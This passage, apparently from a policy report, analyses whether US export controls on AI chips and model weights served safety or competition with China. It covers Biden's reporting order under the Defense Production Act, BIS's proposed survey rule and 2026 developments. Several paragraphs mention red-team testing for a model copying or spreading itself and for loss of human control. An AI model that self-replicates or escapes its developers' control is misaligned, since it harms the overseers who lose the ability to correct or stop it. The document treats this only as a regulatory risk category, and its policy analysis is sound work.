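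The same official would have had more trouble explaining the caps. A well-guarded data center in Poland does not become more dangerous when a cloud company raises the share of its computing power located there from 7% to 8%. The caps make sense mainly as a way to keep most of the world's AI capacity in the United States and among its closest allies. The one possible safety argument for them is that a government can more easily supervise frontier training if it happens in a few friendly countries, but the rule did not set up that supervision. A developer that trained and kept its model in the United States needed no license, and BIS did not require it to test the model for dangerous abilities or for resistance to human control.

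The treatment of open models also fits poorly with a rule about misuse, because the control did more to protect secrets than to prevent harm. A company needed a license to send the weights of a powerful closed model to a single customer in Warsaw, but it could publish the same weights online for anyone, including terrorists, without one. BIS may have had little choice, because its regulations have long excluded published information.

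The rule was therefore both a safety measure and an attempt to keep a lead, but its safety side was narrow. It covered theft and misuse after theft, but not accidents or loss of control by the developer. It also went well beyond rivalry with China, since its caps applied to more than a hundred countries that were not adversaries. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and up to a year to meet some of the security requirements. BIS never enforced any of it, so it is unknown how well the security conditions would have worked.

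### Reasons the law would accept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to cite grounds that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows, and security language also made its rules faster to issue. BIS classified its 2022 rule as one about a "military or foreign affairs function of the United States," which let it avoid the extra White House review that significant regulations normally receive. It also cited that classification, along with a separate exemption in ECRA, as a reason for not seeking public comment before the rule took effect.

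ECRA's policy statement names no rival, so BIS could have written its preambles about any army, police force or terrorist group that might misuse advanced chips. It chose to write mostly about China, and continued to in 2023, when it also had frontier models to discuss. The published text doesn't show whether a career official, a political appointee or the White House made that choice.

The preamble also leaves officials' motives unclear. An official who thought AI companies everywhere were moving dangerously fast, and saw chip controls as the only available way to slow them, could have signed the same text as one who simply wanted the United States to win.

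## Which agencies had the authority and data to act

The necessity claim is that only BIS could have acted on computing power for AI. Whether that is true depends on the kind of action, because refusing a chip to a buyer in Shanghai takes different powers and information from finding out whether a model built in California is dangerous.

Three other agencies had some claim to a role in 2022 and 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory, is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices competition and protects consumers. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also published a framework for a new independent body to license developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

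| Body, 2022–2023 | What it could compel | From whom | How fast | Data it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, export licensing | A license before an export, which BIS could refuse | Exporters and foreign sellers of items under the EAR | At once, by interim final rule or "is informed" letter | License applications and exporters' records |
| BIS, industrial surveys | Answers and records, but no halt to a product | Companies in the United States | Within months | Past surveys, the last on AI from 1994 |
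| NIST | Nothing | Volunteers only | Months to write guidance | Test methods, but no right to companies' results |
| Department of Energy | Nothing from most AI developers | Its own laboratories and contractors | Months to build tests | Nuclear secrets and long experience with supercomputers |
| FTC | Documents in an investigation, and an end to unfair or deceptive practices | Most companies doing business in the United States | Weeks to demand documents, often years to win an order | Consumer complaints and case files |
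| Proposed licensing agency | Registration, audits and a license | Developers of the most capable models | Only after Congress passed a law | None |

### What the other agencies lacked

The Energy Department had expertise in nuclear weapons that the other agencies could not match. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, and many of the people cleared to have it work in the department's laboratories. But neither the department nor NIST could make a company hand over a model. NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but it was voluntary.

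The FTC could demand internal documents from an American developer even if the developer exported nothing. If a company advertised safety tests it had never run, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. It would have had more difficulty acting against a company that made no safety claims and caused consumers no clear injury.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, is the most thorough comparison of these powers. It ranks about a dozen laws by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the training and release of frontier models. The Defense Production Act comes first and the export rules second. Other promising options include emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The memorandum concludes that even all these laws together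 could not support a full licensing system, which would almost certainly require a new law. BIS therefore also lacked the authority for full safety oversight, so the necessity claim can't rest on BIS having had it.

*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends relying on agencies' existing powers, at least in the near term. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Regulatory Options Memo* (2023) points out that a new office inside an existing agency would avoid the cost and delay of creating a new agency, and could use its host's powers and expertise. This is a good argument against waiting for the Blumenthal–Hawley body, but it doesn't favor BIS in particular, because NIST or the Energy Department could also have been the host.

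### Safety reporting under the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration tried to run safety reporting through BIS, starting with Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from American AI developers within 90 days. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

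Biden used one of the milder parts of the Defense Production Act. He relied on section 705, which lets the President collect information, whereas Title I lets the President tell companies which orders to fill first. Section 705 is still broad as written, since it covers inspections of a company's premises and sworn testimony as well as written reports.

Developers of the largest models had to report on three subjects:

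- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to find a system's flaws by attacking it, and what the company had done about them.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the order told companies to report any tests they had done on four dangers: helping terrorists and other non-state groups seeking biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and a model copying or spreading itself. The last is a danger of losing control of a model, which BIS had left out of its chip rules and which does not depend on the nationality of the developer or the customer.

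The order set the reporting threshold for models at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which BIS later also used for exports of model weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

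Running at full speed, a cluster at that limit would reach the line for models in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds

or about 11.6 days. It would contain roughly 100,000 chips that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A developer with a tenth as many chips could still train a reportable model in about four months without owning a reportable cluster, so the order needed both tests.

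The scheme was broad, but it only required developers to report information. Biden's order did not require them to run any particular test, so a company that had never tested for a danger had no result to report. The order also did not let Commerce delay or forbid a model's release.

### Why the job went to a survey office

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September 2024 it published a plan for regular reporting, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (BIS, 2024). The official in charge worked in the bureau's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which surveys industries that matter to defense and does not license exports. Its surveys, often requested by the armed forces or NASA, cover topics such as employment, supply chains and research spending.

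BIS traced its authority to the power Congress gave the President in section 705. President Obama delegated that power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 executive order, and Commerce delegated it to BIS. The survey office also had standing clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how agencies collect information from the public, and BIS planned to use that clearance for the AI reports. The office therefore had the legal power, forms and confidentiality rules before anyone asked it about AI.

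BIS had little recent knowledge of the American AI industry. The agency had last assessed it in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

This history resembles that of the chips, where an old classification of goods put BIS in charge. But the difference between them matters for the necessity claim, because Congress itself assigned export controls to the Secretary of Commerce in ECRA, whereas the President could choose which agency received the power to collect information under section 705. Biden could have signed an order giving it to the Energy Department. The law did not require him to choose BIS, although it was the convenient choice and perhaps the only one that could have met a 90-day deadline.

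### Safety questions with defense reasons

In its explanation of the proposed rule, BIS planned to question any American citizen, permanent resident or company, and anyone else in the United States, whose work crossed the thresholds. Acting under a different law from its usual export controls, it asked American companies whether their models could spread by themselves. If the bureau's culture had led it to overlook dangers from American developers, one would expect it to ask only about foreigners. This counts in favor of the instrument mechanism over the mission mechanism, though Biden's order had dictated most of the questions.

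Nearly all the reasons BIS gave were about defense. It argued that military equipment, intelligence devices and security software would come to depend on large models, and that American manufacturers would have to adopt them to remain competitive. An unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in a military setting, so the government needed to know how developers had tested it. BIS also wanted the information to decide whether to "stimulate development" of such models. An official worried that companies were developing them too fast would not have given that reason for collecting safety data.

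BIS had little freedom here because it could use section 705 only for purposes connected with the Act, such as studying whether industry could support national defense. The Act's definition of defense includes homeland security. BIS's proposal referred to "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" and did not name China, although its chip rules had named China throughout. So the law again affected the wording, but it did not make the scheme a measure against one country.

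Critics thought Biden's order stretched the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected to using a Cold War statute to require testing and reporting of AI models. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider reforms before renewing the Act. The Institute for Law & AI found the main public arguments against the order's legality weak, but it considered the order unusual because it called for reports that continued indefinitely, while earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at one moment. A White House spokesperson called the mandate enforceable, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*.

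### A proposal that never became a rule

Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and another seven to clarify any answer if BIS asked. A company with nothing new to report would have had to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

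BIS kept the thresholds for training and total computing power but changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the required speed of the links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so a developer could not have avoided the rule by splitting its chips between two buildings joined by a fast connection. BIS would have used a separate survey for biological models.

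BIS estimated that responding would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. It expected the thresholds to cover at most 15 companies, which works out to 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a very small burden for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

BIS accepted public comments on its proposed reporting rule until October 11, 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and another order that month directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's. BIS did not issue a final rule, and American developers had no continuing duty to report their safety tests to it.

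The chip controls may have crowded out the safety work. In the three months after comments closed, BIS added many names to the Entity List and finished the AI Diffusion Rule, one of the most complicated rules it has ever written. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House under Biden, said in an interview for *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the administration "spent a year talking about" the Diffusion Rule, which dealt only with the international side of the problem.

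The timing is consistent with chip controls crowding out the reporting rule, but doesn't prove it. The survey office was separate from the staff who write chip controls. BIS also put the reporting rule out for comment, while ECRA let it issue chip rules first and take comments later. A rule that has to wait for comments is more likely to be unfinished when an election comes. Even if BIS had finished, Trump could have revoked the underlying order. Section 705 survived the revocation, so he could also have continued the reports.

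### What BIS could see

In a license application, the exporter describes one sale to BIS, including the item, its quantity and price, the buyer, the final user and the intended use. BIS can compare these details with other applications. No other civilian agency had better records for deciding whether a shipment of chips might reach a Chinese weapons laboratory.

BIS's export licensing records don't cover chips installed in the United States. A company could install 100,000 chips in Tennessee without applying to BIS, even though the world's most capable models were coming from American data centers.

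The reports on clusters and training runs would have filled much of this gap. With them, BIS might have noticed a developer that had a huge cluster but had reported no model. This is the best argument for having one bureau handle both chip export controls and safety reports, though it is weaker than it looks. The licensing staff had records of chips leaving the country, while the safety reports were to come from companies using chips in the United States. An Energy Department official could have compared a developer's cluster with its training runs just as easily.

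It's also unclear how much BIS had learned from its first survey. Eight months later, it estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. It cited published research by Epoch AI, a private group that tracks large models, to show that the threshold for models was above nearly everything in use. Perhaps BIS knew more and kept it confidential. It needed the estimate only to show that the rule would not burden small businesses.

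Survey answers also give officials only the company's own account of its tests, and officials would need the model to check the results. NIST obtained that access by request in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) their major new models before and after release. The government then had one agency that could legally demand answers from companies and another that could test models itself, but only with the developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out some frontier companies and did not make the testing transparent to the public.

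BIS and the AI Safety Institute also had very different budgets. For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave BIS $191 million for all its work and allowed up to $10 million for the institute. In July 2026 BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding alone from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). That increase is almost 18 times the institute's 2024 allowance. Enforcement money mostly pays for people who investigate smuggling and illegal sales, and it would do little for model testing. The gap shows that the government was more willing to fund BIS's work than the institute's. It doesn't show that BIS took money from safety work, since Congress could have raised both budgets.

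### Denying chips and checking models

There are really two necessity claims here, and only one of them holds up.

To keep advanced chips from China in 2022, the government needed BIS or something very like it. The Treasury could have used emergency economic powers to block named Chinese companies, but controlling every chip above a certain speed also requires technical definitions, a control list and officers who can process thousands of applications. BIS had all of these. A determined president could have used emergency powers to build them elsewhere, but that would have taken a long time, and Chinese companies would have kept buying chips in the meantime. Because BIS was the only agency ready to impose the controls, the claim that it was necessary is close to true for most practical purposes.

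Agencies other than BIS could have handled safety oversight. BIS's export powers did not reach an American company that trained and kept a model at home. BIS could collect information from such companies under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but the President could have assigned that power to another department. Other agencies also had relevant expertise. Biden's order had BIS collect the companies' answers, but it told NIST to write the red-teaming guidance and the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats.

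Officials could in theory have controlled chips much more strictly within the United States. The Institute for Law & AI describes a scheme in which the government would use Title I of the Defense Production Act to allocate chips only to developers that met licensing conditions. BIS administers the regulations for Title I, but six agencies hold the power to use it. The institute considers such a scheme unlikely because no administration has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War.

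In 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI judged that he probably meant Title I, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's requests for information. The threat set no legal precedent, and a court might have rejected the demand. But the episode weakens the argument that only BIS had leverage over AI developers.

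A defender of the bureau might answer that this comparison is too abstract. In practice, Congress had passed no AI safety law, NIST had no power to compel anyone, and only BIS had shown it could quickly write and enforce technical rules for AI hardware, so using an imperfect agency was better than using none. This seems to me a serious defense of Biden's choice in 2023, but it defends a temporary arrangement that lasted less than 15 months.

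### New arrangements in 2026

President Trump addressed dangerous models again in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days and that the final order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance.

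The Congressional Research Service's list of agencies with tasks under the order does not include BIS. The National Security Agency leads the classified tests that determine which models the order covers. The Treasury leads the work on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, with support from NIST. So when a president wanted an early look at American models, he could use agencies other than BIS. Most of them were security agencies, which suggests that officials outside an export bureau also come to see AI as a security matter. The Service describes a shift from safety, meaning making models follow human values, toward protecting systems from attack.

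The scheme has weaknesses: developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find a serious flaw, and the order provided no new funding.

CAISI still does the model testing within Commerce. At a House hearing in July 2026, members asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, whether his bureau had done its own analysis before Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June. He replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary process, S&P Global reported.

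Kessler's remark suggests a new version of the necessity claim. CAISI and the National Security Agency can examine a model only if its developer agrees, and the threat of an export restriction gives developers a reason to agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and calls the restriction on Anthropic, together with a request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, a de facto licensing scheme. But an export power is an odd way to get developers to accept safety tests, because its legal basis is foreigners' access to a model, and a model could be dangerous even if only Americans used it.

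The next steps also relied on consent. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on super intelligence that no court could enforce. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton may be able to coordinate agencies that have been working separately, but only Congress can give him new powers over private companies.

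Congress had not settled on any of several proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before release, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes security testing of frontier models. Even the older power, under the Defense Production Act, was uncertain. Most of that Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee had voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to extend it to 2031. ECRA has no expiry date, so the government's power to control AI exports was more secure than its power to ask American developers what they were building.

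Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go beyond reporting and adopt mandatory standards set by government, tests before release, and a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous model. It says no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It wants Congress to direct "one or more designated federal agencies" to punish developers that fail, but does not specify which ones.

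## What officials and reporters say about who drove the policy, 2021 to 2024

The text of the chip rules doesn't show who decided to focus them on China, but several people involved have since discussed the decision, and reporters have reconstructed other parts of it. If the focus came from BIS's own habits, these accounts should show the bureau adopting it first or pressing it on the White House. They mostly show the White House adopting it first or pressing it on the bureau, though nearly everyone who has spoken had a policy to defend or attack.

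### A China policy before the chip rule

In July 2021, fifteen months before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at a summit of the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2021), he described an early internet era in which people expected technology to spread democracy, followed by an "authoritarian counterrevolution". He wanted a third wave that would favor democracies again. He named Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and Beijing's network of surveillance cameras (White House, 2021).

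The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that the first Trump administration had already used BIS's powers against Chinese technology companies, mostly by adding firms such as Huawei to the Entity List. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, sees "a continuity of action" between the two presidents. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, a 2026 interview, he credits Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, and Pottinger's colleagues with stopping sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Estevez has a reason to stress continuity, because it makes his controls look like settled national policy. But the Huawei listing is on record and came years before BIS wrote a rule about AI chips.

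The most useful evidence on timing comes from *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS officials told GAO that they began developing the first rule in spring 2022. They drew on information they had received that January from the National Security Council, the White House staff that Sullivan led, and on public comments about emerging technologies that BIS had collected in 2018.

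GAO does not describe what the council sent in January, which could have been an instruction to restrict China's access to chips or only an analysis of the problem. The bureau also already had the 2018 comments to draw on. Only Commerce wrote the text of the rules, but the White House was involved before drafting began and remained involved. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, reviewed the drafts and sent them to six departments, although the 2022 rule was exempt from the fullest form of White House review.

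### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before BIS released the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a change in export policy (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He wanted the United States to have "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, replacing a "sliding scale" that kept it only a couple of generations ahead. A commenter later quoted the announcement to BIS.

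The difference grows with time. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. Under a sliding scale of two generations, officials raise the limit whenever American chips improve, so a Chinese buyer's best chip is always a quarter as fast as the best American one. If officials instead fix the limit at today's best chip, the best American chip after five generations is 32 times as fast as the Chinese buyer's, unless China can make a better one itself.

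Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, repeated the new aim two weeks later at an event recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He described it as extending "absolute advantage". He also said it made no sense to restrict technology that China could copy overnight or that a company in another country would sell instead. The White House staff were therefore thinking about how controls should work as well as what they were for.

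Chhabra's later account of Cold War export controls makes BIS an unlikely source of the new aim. He said the Western committee that coordinated exports to the Soviet bloc did not try to keep the Soviets a fixed two generations behind. That rule of thumb, he said, caught on after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no comparable rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant and critic of the controls, similarly cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, as saying that export controls were not designed to preserve American technological dominance. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo calls the policy of keeping the largest possible lead the "Sullivan Doctrine". If Chhabra and Wolf are right, BIS inherited a milder practice than the policy it carried out in October 2022.

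Sullivan's 2022 speech is good evidence because he gave it before the rule and could not have adjusted it to fit the results. But BIS had been drafting for months by then, and it told GAO that his remarks previewed its rule. The speech alone is therefore not enough to tell whether he was giving BIS its policy or announcing one that BIS had helped to form. The council's involvement in January makes it more likely that he was giving BIS its policy.

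One passage suggests that the experience of using export controls also influenced officials. Sullivan pointed to the controls that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year, which he said had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" to use against adversaries. The experience with Russia may well have made the White House more ambitious, but it can't have started the work on China's chips, because the council's information reached BIS before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

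In the 2022 speech, Sullivan presented AI as a source of discoveries, economic growth and military power, and said nothing about AI accidents or models that escape human control. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the administration's policy as "compete like hell", while managing the competition so that it did not become a conflict. He did not mention managing the competition in the speech, but the administration did act on that aim. In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to Beijing and agreed to regular talks on trade, which she hoped would reduce "miscalculation" (Fortune, 2023).

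### Chhabra's later explanation

By September 2025 Chhabra had become head of national security policy at Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the development of language models had been "a big focus" when the controls went into place. He said officials talked about nuclear modeling and weapons design because people found those uses easiest to understand. Advanced chips did serve those purposes, he added, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer guessed that 2% or less of the chips went directly to nuclear modeling and similar uses.

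If Chhabra is right, the preamble to the 2022 rule, with its references to nuclear calculations, is a poor guide to what the White House cared about most. But even in his account, the controls weren't a safety measure, because he feared that any powerful AI built in China would end up serving its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and argued that the United States should keep a wide lead.

Chhabra's recollection may be unreliable because he gave it three years after the event, when ChatGPT's success had made an early interest in language models look far-sighted, and because his employer campaigns for strict chip controls. At Brookings in 2022, he included AI only "to some degree" among the computing technologies that mattered most, and Sullivan's speech that month did not mention language models. Officials may have discussed them in private and avoided the subject in public. The council's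 papers from that year could settle the question, but they are not public.

### What Commerce wanted

According to WIRED's 2025 account of the Biden controls, the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored approach. This counts against the explanation that the mission of BIS, a Commerce bureau, made the policy strict.

GAO's description of the drafting mentions no such disagreement, but Estevez's interview supports WIRED's account in two places. He considered a rule that would have automatically extended the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, but decided against it, partly because some of those subsidiaries were harmless and cutting off sales to them could hurt American and allied companies without helping security. He also "wasn't a big fan" of parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, though he thought its overall method was good.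 Bureau heads rarely express doubts about rules their own bureaus issued, and his doubts suggest that he did not control everything in this one.

Estevez supported strict controls. He told The Wire China that the goal was "to sustain as big a gap as we could", much as Sullivan had put it. He came to BIS after a long career in the Defense Department, where he helped buy weapons, and he compared denying China the best chips to having better radar. His time at the Pentagon seems to have shaped his outlook more than his work at a trade bureau did.

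He recalled a checklist that officials went through before each major control:

- What are we trying to achieve?
- Is the control likely to achieve it?
- Can we enforce it?
- How will it affect industry?
- Do we need allies?
- How is the adversary likely to retaliate?

For chips, his answer to the first question was to slow AI development for military uses in China. The checklist shows how a careful export bureau can have no reason to ask about safety at an American laboratory. It starts with an aim and tests whether a control would serve it, so a danger that involves no foreign adversary has no obvious place on the list. This is some of the better evidence for the instrument explanation, although it is one man's recollection.

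Raimondo's statements are harder to interpret because she adjusted them to her audience. In Beijing she said that the United States did not seek to hold China's economy back. A few months later she was asking for more money to run the controls, and the title of Martin (2023), *'We cannot let China get these chips'*, quotes her. In December 2024, a month before she left office, she told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion program to support American chipmaking and research, mattered more than export controls (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*).

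Estevez reads her last remark as consistent with the policy, though it sounds like a rejection. He says they both expected the controls to work only until Chinese companies learned to make equally good chips, so the United States had to keep advancing in the meantime. That reading fits all three statements. Her department also handed out the CHIPS Act money, which gave her a reason to praise it above the controls. In either case, she was comparing two ways of staying ahead of China. Neither her remarks nor WIRED's account shows Commerce objecting to the race itself.

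Congress backed the White House on the controls. Both parties welcomed them, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). If the Commerce Department had preferred a shorter list of controls, it would have had few powerful allies outside the industry it regulated.

### Where the idea of controlling computing power came from

Some critics think the policy went wrong before it reached any agency. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo argues that compute governance began among AI safety researchers who wanted to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI. He writes that in 2021 and 2022 that concern "morphed" into a focus on China. He had earlier argued, in an article with the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, that neither country could win an AI arms race.

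Triolo names two early works. One is a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others on the malicious use of AI. Its subject fits his account, since criminals and terrorists can misuse AI as well as governments. The other, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on openness in AI development, fits much less well. In the passage Triolo quotes, Bostrom judged that a company or small group was more likely to gain a large advantage through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power. That is closer to a reason not to focus on chips. Triolo claims only that Bostrom "indirectly seeded" some of the ideas, but the passage doesn't support even that very well.

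The dates are also a problem for his account. By 2021 the National Security Commission on AI had warned about China's plans and called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Trump's officials had acted against Huawei even earlier. The government therefore did not need to narrow a general concern about misuse to end up focusing on China. It seems more likely that officials already pursuing a China policy took up the researchers' idea because chips offered a practical way to carry out that policy. Triolo partly accepts this when he also attributes the controls to enthusiasm in Washington for "choke point technologies".

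He is more persuasive about individuals. Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In a 2024 essay Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI and keep chips from its adversaries. The essay came two years after the first rule and can't have caused it, but it shows that someone could move from warning about a race to seeking an advantage over rivals without working in an export bureau.

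A few of the policy's architects also had links to safety research. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes WIRED as tracing the key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at the Georgetown center CSET and the White House science office, including Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Triolo writes that former CSET staff worked on the controls at both the White House and Commerce. People who shared a set of ideas therefore held posts both inside and outside the bureau, so the two groups are harder to separate than the tilt claim implies. Their careers don't show why they supported the controls, though, and none of these accounts quotes Matheny or Buchanan on their reasons.

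Triolo leads work on China and technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy whose clients could gain from looser controls. He overstates his case when he writes that officials made no effort to bring in people who understood the supply chains. GAO reports that BIS consulted a committee of industry and government representatives on how to limit market disruption, and took technical advice from other departments.

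### Export controls on models

In October 2023 Karen Hao reported in the Atlantic that Commerce was weighing export controls on general-purpose AI models. The chip update BIS issued that month did not require a license for models, but its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did. The later rule makes her report credible, but it doesn't show whether the proposal began with BIS, the White House or someone outside government.

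Biden signed his order on safety reporting in the same month as her report, so the government was considering two policies on AI models at once. One would ask American developers to report what their models could do, and the other would decide which foreigners could have them. BIS was to handle both, so its involvement alone doesn't explain why the reporting policy never became a rule.

### Companies and the story of a race

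Technology companies were warning about China long before the chip rules. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on technologies such as face recognition. Transformer lists many such cases. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI and that his organization needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. The defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI used similar warnings to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

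These examples show that companies helped spread the story of a race, but not that they caused the chip controls. Nvidia, which had the most to lose, has called export controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed making them stricter. Anthropic has supported them, but most of the evidence of its influence dates from after 2022. Industry influence more likely came through the commission that recommended controls in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry.

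The lobbying had a clearer effect on safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents could have made that argument whichever federal agency licensed chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some of the move away from safety that critics blame on BIS may therefore have come from companies that wanted less regulation and had found that citing China was an effective way to argue for it.

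Transformer gets at least one detail wrong by describing the October 2022 controls as covering model weights, which BIS first controlled in 2025. It discloses its funding, which comes mainly from the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy. That funder also paid for work at CSET, so Transformer's criticism of that network goes against the funder's apparent interest and deserves some extra weight.

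It also repeats a claim from Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. That may be true of the conversations, but China can't have been the policy's only concern, because Biden's reporting order covered dangers that would exist even if China had no AI industry.

### Who has not spoken

The testimony suggests that the China focus came from the White House. Sullivan favored it before BIS began drafting, his staff gave the bureau information in January 2022, and WIRED and Estevez both suggest that Commerce preferred narrower rules. Because these accounts come from people with different interests, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single account.

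Officials and reporters say almost nothing about the bureau's career staff, whose habits are central to the mission explanation. Sullivan and Chhabra worked in the White House, and Raimondo and Estevez were political appointees. Estevez praised his civil servants as people who would give "their best effort regardless of what party" was in power, but a former boss could be expected to say that. Nobody has reported what the licensing officers thought AI's dangers were, or whether any of them suggested a different kind of rule.

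The testimony also does not rule out the instrument explanation. Officials recall arguments about which chips and which Chinese companies to restrict, and people whose tool was export licensing would naturally have those arguments. Sullivan's remarks on Russia suggest that success with a tool can lead its users to make more ambitious plans. To learn whether the lack of a safety tool limited his plans, an interviewer would have to ask him what he would have done in 2022 with an agency that could inspect American models.

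## How policy changed under a new president while the agency stayed the same

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with different aims for AI, while BIS kept its place in the Commerce Department, its statute and its regulations. The next two years are therefore a rough test of whether placing the controls in BIS determined the policy. If it did, the controls on China should have kept tightening as they had since 2022. Instead they tightened, loosened and tightened again, and BIS publicly attributed the last change to other parts of the government.

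### Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule

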